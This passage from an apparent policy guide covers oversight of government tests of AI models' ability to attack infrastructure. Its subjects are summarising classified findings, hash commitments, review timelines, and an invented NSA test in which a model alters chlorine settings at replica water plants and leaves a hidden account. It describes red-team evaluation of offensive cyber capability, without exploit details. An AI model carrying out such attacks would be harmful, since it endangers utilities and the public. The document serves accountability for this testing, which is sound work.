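> We assess with moderate confidence that the model can open circuit breakers at small substations if an attacker already has a maintenance contractor's login. It did so at 9 of 12 replica substations, with up to 20 tries at each. A tester corrected its network settings in two of the nine successes. Energy Department engineers doubt that the result applies to most real substations. Five replicas lacked a lockout switch that most utilities use. The model succeeded at all five, but at only four of the other seven. It got in through an unrepaired flaw in one make of relay.

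A bad summary might read:

> The model can shut down electricity substations. In government tests, it took control of 75% of the substations it attacked. Some experts believe the risk may be lower.

| Bad summary | Problem |
|---|---|
| "can shut down electricity substations" | The secret report covers only breakers at small substations, and only if the attacker has a login. The summary also leaves out the moderate confidence. |
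| "75% of the substations it attacked" | The percentage is correct, but readers may think these were real substations and that the model had no help. |
| "Some experts believe the risk may be lower" | Readers can't tell who disagreed, or that they had a specific reason. |
| No mention of the relay | Readers don't know that officials left anything out. |

A good summary could keep all five elements without revealing which relay is vulnerable:

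> We have moderate confidence that the model can open circuit breakers at small electricity substations if an attacker already has a contractor's login. It did so at nine of 12 laboratory copies, with up to 20 tries at each and help from a tester in two cases. Energy Department engineers doubt that this applies to most real substations, because five of the copies lacked a common safety switch. The model succeeded at all five of those, but at only four of the other seven. We have left out how it got in because some owners have not yet repaired the flaw.

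This is about 100 words long. It is also more useful to a utility, which can check whether it has the safety switch and who holds contractor logins.

If officials can't publish a fact that would change readers' conclusions, they can at least state the direction of the change in the summary, as METR did in its review of Anthropic.

### Proving that nobody has changed the report

People without clearances can't do this check. But if officials release the secret report years later, a cryptographic commitment can show that it is the same text. The agency would take four steps:

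1. It saves the final report as a computer file and adds a long random number to the end.
2. It runs the file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of almost any size into a fingerprint of 64 characters.
3. It publishes the fingerprint straight away and keeps the file secret.
4. When it eventually releases the report, it also releases the random number, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the fingerprints.

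Changing even one comma produces a completely different fingerprint. There is no known practical way to write a second report with the same fingerprint, so the agency can't swap the text later without changing it.

The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, anyone who suspected that the secret text was either "The model crossed the threshold" or "The model did not cross the threshold" could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matched. With a 256-bit random number, they would have to try up to 2<sup>256</sup> versions of each sentence, a 78-digit number.

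A single fingerprint for the whole report would be little use if officials later released it with passages blacked out, because nobody could recalculate the fingerprint without the missing words. The agency could instead fingerprint each paragraph separately, using a different random number for each. Readers could then verify the released paragraphs and count the missing ones. The fingerprints for a 200-paragraph report would take up only 6,400 bytes.

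Congress could use the fingerprint immediately. If the agency gave committee staff the file and the random number, the staff could confirm that they had the version the agency committed to, not one edited for them.

#### Two proposals for secret processes

Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, considered a harder problem, in which both the government's records and the rules it must follow are secret. They proposed publishing commitments to the records in a form that nobody can backdate. The government would then use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. The public could verify that the records complied with the rules without reading either.

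In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a system for court orders that let police obtain people's data from technology companies. Judges often seal these orders, and some stay secret because the court forgets about them. Under the proposal, a judge would post a commitment to each order on a public ledger, along with the date when the secrecy ends. The police would post a commitment to their request and a proof that it matched an order. The company would do the same for the data it handed over. Courts could also calculate national totals without showing one another their own figures.

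The researchers built the main parts and found them fast enough for the federal courts. Each proof was 287 bytes and took at most about a third of a second to verify. They tested messages of up to 1,232 bytes, long enough for an email address or a short order but much shorter than a typical report on an AI model.

A testing agency could adapt these ideas by committing to its scoring rule before a test and to the log of each run as the run finished. Later it could prove that its published total matched the committed scores. The number of commitments would also show how many runs there had been. If the CIA had done this with its spin tests, the Energy Department could have seen immediately that there were 31 tests, not five.

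#### Why this can't show that a finding is true

A commitment proves only that a particular text existed when the agency published the fingerprint. The agency can still refuse to release the text, although MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* describes a commitment as an "iron-clad promise" to publish later. If the agency refused, the public would at least know that the text existed and could ask for it.

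Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make a log match what happened. In their system, the police and a company could collude to post matching false records, or to post nothing. They expect honest participants to report some cheating, and judges to check the records when a case reaches court.

AI tests have the same weakness. If a tester records a failed attack as a success, the agency can commit to the false score and then give a valid proof that its total is correct. The proof wouldn't catch honest mistakes either. The CIA could have published a fingerprint of its claim that the tubes matched Zippe's centrifuge, and anyone could have confirmed years later that the wording hadn't changed. Finding the error still required someone to measure the tubes and compare them with Zippe's design.

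## A worked review from first request to public summary

The agencies in this example are real, but the people, events and test results are invented. On Monday 1 March 2027, a developer gives the NSA early access to a new AI model. NSA testers try it on 24 replica water-treatment plants, and the model starts with a password for each control network. At 18 of them, it changes the setting that controls how much chlorine goes into the water. The testers write in their draft finding that the model "can make drinking water unsafe".

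The developer plans to release the model to trusted partners on 31 March, so the government has 30 days. That limit was a compromise between the 90 days in a leaked draft of Trump's order and the 14 that technology companies wanted, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that officials have encouraged companies to send versions as close to public release as possible. Testing a late version makes the results more relevant to the final product, but it leaves the developer little time to fix anything the testers find. The voluntary framework might let officials ask for more time, but outsiders can't tell because it hasn't been published.

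### How long each kind of check takes

An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor takes 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a site for cleared workers. A professor who needed one by 1 March 2027 would have needed to apply around 1 July 2026. GAO found that average waits for new Top Secret clearances grew from 2022 to 2025, but they have since fallen. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projects 146 days for the fastest 90% of high-risk cases in the spring of 2026, down from 220 the previous summer but still above the target of 75. All these figures are rough. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a recruitment site's guide, GAO found in December 2025 that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate.

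Someone who already has a clearance can start much sooner. Transferring one within the War Department takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). An engineer from an Energy Department laboratory might wait longer, and the NSA would still have to approve each reader for each compartment. Agencies can also let people start work after a preliminary check, which takes about 24 days for high-risk jobs, but this doesn't by itself allow them to read Top Secret logs.

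A JASON summer study takes six to eight weeks, but the public may wait much longer for the result. A 2022 law required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to commission a study of research security, which NSF later released. JASON did the study in the summer of 2023, and Kemp, Prince and colleagues (2024, *JASON Report*) presented it to research universities the following June.

An inspector general can issue an urgent alert within weeks, but a full audit is slow. The Homeland Security inspector general, who oversees CISA, finished 79 of 102 audits within a year in fiscal 2017. In fiscal 2020, the office finished seven of 67 within a year, and 35 took more than 18 months, according to GAO figures quoted by MeriTalk. Other offices may be faster, since GAO's *DHS Office of Inspector General* (2021) found long-standing management weaknesses in the Homeland Security office.

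According to GAO's *The Report Process*, GAO takes about three months to design an audit once staff are available, and about 14 days to issue the report after the agency comments. The fieldwork and the agency's review of the draft come in between. GAO timed the Pentagon's reviews between May and November 2024 and found that comments took 42 days on average. Checks for classified information averaged 74 days, against a deadline of 30, and the longest took 182. Only six reports needed this check, so the average could easily change. At that average, a typical GAO report on a classified subject would need at least 90 + 74 + 14 = 178 days, plus the fieldwork.

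| Check | Time needed | Finish if it began on 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of a clearance within the War Department | Up to 2 days | 3 March |
| Pentagon security review of a draft | 74 days on average | 14 May |
| JASON study | 6 to 8 weeks, in summer | About August, for the sponsor only |
| GAO report | 178 days plus fieldwork | After 26 August |
| New Top Secret clearance for a contractor | 243 days on average | 30 October |
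| Inspector general's audit | Often over 18 months | Often after 1 September 2028 |

Only the transfer fits into 30 days. Even the 90 days in the draft order would have been enough for only the transfer and the security review.

### What to arrange before the model arrives

The first request therefore has to come before anyone knows what the finding will be. On 11 January the chair and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee ask the NSA's director for an outside review of the agency's next finding about water systems. On 12 February the director and the National Academies sign the terms of the review. The Academies choose three reviewers who already have clearances: a hacking specialist, a statistician and an engineer who has run a water plant. The NSA approves their access to the necessary compartments before 1 March.

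A second team, from an FFRDC, will rerun some of the tests. Liu concedes in the Federation of American Scientists proposal that an outside assessor adds time and cost, but considers this manageable. Even if the centre is already under contract, the NSA has to order this work and reserve the replicas in advance.

The developer must also agree in writing to let the second team use the model. Trump's order, as printed in the Federal Register, describes access for "the Federal Government", and a contractor's staff may not count as part of it. The same agreement should let the NSA keep the tested version after 30 March.

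The Pentagon also names the official who will check the public summary for classified information. It told GAO that it had met the 30-day deadline whenever GAO supplied tentative classification markings with a draft. GAO had not tracked whether this was so, but marking each paragraph while writing takes the reviewers little effort.

### The timetable

| Date | Document | Who signs it | Sign of failure |
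|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Request for a review | Committee chair and vice-chair | They ask for a briefing but not for the logs |
| 12 February | Terms of the review | NSA director and the National Academies | The NSA can replace reviewers it dislikes |
| 1 March | Receipt recording the model's version and safeguards | Developer and NSA test leader | The developer later substitutes another version |
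| 12 March | Draft finding, with logs of every run | NSA test leader | The failed runs are missing |
| 12 March | Warning about the flaw in the controller | Treasury official | The manufacturer has not replied after a week |
| 22 March | Rerun report | Leader of the second team | The NSA picked the plants to retest |
| 24 March | Reviewers' report, including any dissent | All three reviewers | One reviewer has not signed, and nobody explains why |
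| 29 March | Decision on whether the model is covered | NSA director | The director decided before reading the reviewers' report |
| 28 April | Public summary | NSA director | The reviewers will not confirm that it matches the secret report |

The warning about the controller should not wait for the review, because the flaw needs fixing whether the model exploited it at 18 plants or at three. Trump's order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs.

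The second team has time to repeat only part of the test. The model gets up to 20 tries at each plant, and each try can take three hours. Eight plants could need 8 × 20 × 3 = 480 hours, or five days on four replicas running day and night. All 24 could take 15 days. The reviewers draw eight plants at random, and the NSA's testers had succeeded at six of them. The second team also succeeds at six, though not exactly the same six.

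The engineer notices that the replicas simulate their pumps in software, so the test can't show how much chlorine a real pump would deliver, or whether staff would notice in time. The NSA accepts this and changes the finding from "can make drinking water unsafe" to "can change the chlorine setting at small water-treatment plants".

The statistician still objects that the 24 replicas use only three designs, so the result may not apply to most small plants. The other reviewers disagree. She writes half a page explaining her view, and it goes into the report.

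If the NSA is late with its comments, the reviewers can finish without them, as GAO did with three reports in 2024. They can't skip the check for classified information. The NSA submits the summary for that check on 29 March. At the Pentagon's average speed it would come out on 11 June, and at its slowest on 27 September. Here the official has been reading drafts since mid-March and meets the 30-day deadline, but trusted partners have still had the model for four weeks. The summary reads:

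> In March 2027 the NSA tested a new AI model on 24 copies of small water-treatment plants. The model started with a password for the control network and had up to 20 tries at each plant. It changed the chlorine setting at 18 of them. A second team repeated the test at eight of the plants and got the same number of successes as the first test had at those eight. The tests did not show whether the model could make water unsafe, because the copies had no real pumps. One of the three reviewers thinks the copies were too alike to represent most small plants. We have left out how the model got in because some utilities have not yet installed the fix.

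### If the reviewers disagree with the agency

Now suppose the second team succeeds at only three of the eight plants. If the model had a 75% chance at each plant, it would do this badly less than 3% of the time, so the reviewers look for another explanation.

The reviewers find a difference between the two teams' tests in the logs. The NSA's testers had not reset the controllers between tries, while the second team had wiped them every time. So when the model created a hidden account on its fourth try in the NSA's test, the account was still there on the fifth.

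The NSA replies that its own test was more realistic because real attackers keep any access they gain. The reviewers answer that a utility might notice a strange account before the attacker came back. Both arguments are reasonable, and choosing between them requires evidence about how often small utilities spot an intruder, which neither test provides.

The second team can still settle one part of the dispute before the access period ends. From 24 to 29 March, it tries the same eight plants again, this time without resets. If it succeeds at about six, the resets probably explain the difference. If it again succeeds at about three, something else is wrong with the original test, and the director should not rely on the figure of 18 out of 24.

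Suppose the team succeeds at six. The reviewers and the test leader then sign a single page giving both results, the point they still dispute and the evidence that would settle it. On the usual reading of Trump's order, the director can label the model as covered even if all three reviewers object. But the public summary should include the disagreement:

A second team succeeded at six of eight plants when it didn't reset the equipment between tries, but at only three when it did. The NSA thinks real attackers could build on earlier break-ins, but the reviewers think many utilities would notice the attackers before they could do that.

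If the summary gives only the 18 out of 24, the review has failed, however good the secret report is.

### What each body could do about the disagreement

The developer could release the model on 31 March as planned, since nothing in Section 3 of Trump's order lets the government block the release. Or it could voluntarily wait a few more weeks, which would give the agency time to study how utilities detect intruders.

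The Commerce Department could try to restrict the model with export controls, as it did with Fable 5. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (Atlantic Council, 2026) proposes that officials should have to write a finding of broad, ongoing harm before ordering a company to suspend a public model. Congress's commerce and intelligence committees would get the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. In this example, the committees could compare the finding with the reviewers' objections. The article also warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can be used against them.

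The White House could ask its AI task force to hear both sides. The task force has adopted a charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), but its head also oversees the NSA.

The Senate Intelligence Committee could act fastest. In April it could question the test leader and the reviewers together in a closed hearing, with the signed page in front of everyone. Its chair could then write to the director to request a study of how utilities detect intruders and set a deadline for it. If the NSA sends only a senior official who has not read the logs, the hearing will probably achieve little.

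An inspector general would be most useful if someone had hidden the problem. Emails and interviews could show whether the test leader knew about the missing resets and left them out of the draft finding, but not whether the resets made the test less realistic.

Under its protocols, GAO gives priority first to work that Congress has required, then to requests from congressional and committee leaders, and then to requests from individual members. The committee's chair should therefore sign the request. Even if GAO started on 30 March, a typical timetable would run past 24 September. If the model was on sale to the public by then, GAO could buy access and run both versions of the test itself.

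JASON would be better suited to the general question of when testers should reset equipment, which affects every later test. It could study this in the summer if the Pentagon had a contract in place. But a sponsor can play down the answer, as the Pentagon did with a study of science and national security that JASON finished in May 2009. The Pentagon withheld most of the study until the Federation of American Scientists appealed, then released all of it a year after JASON finished it. In an accompanying memo, the Pentagon called the study "one perspective" among several and noted that it did not use a comprehensive set of data. Readers could still see both the advice and the objection, and the NSA could likewise publish its reply alongside the reviewers' conclusions.
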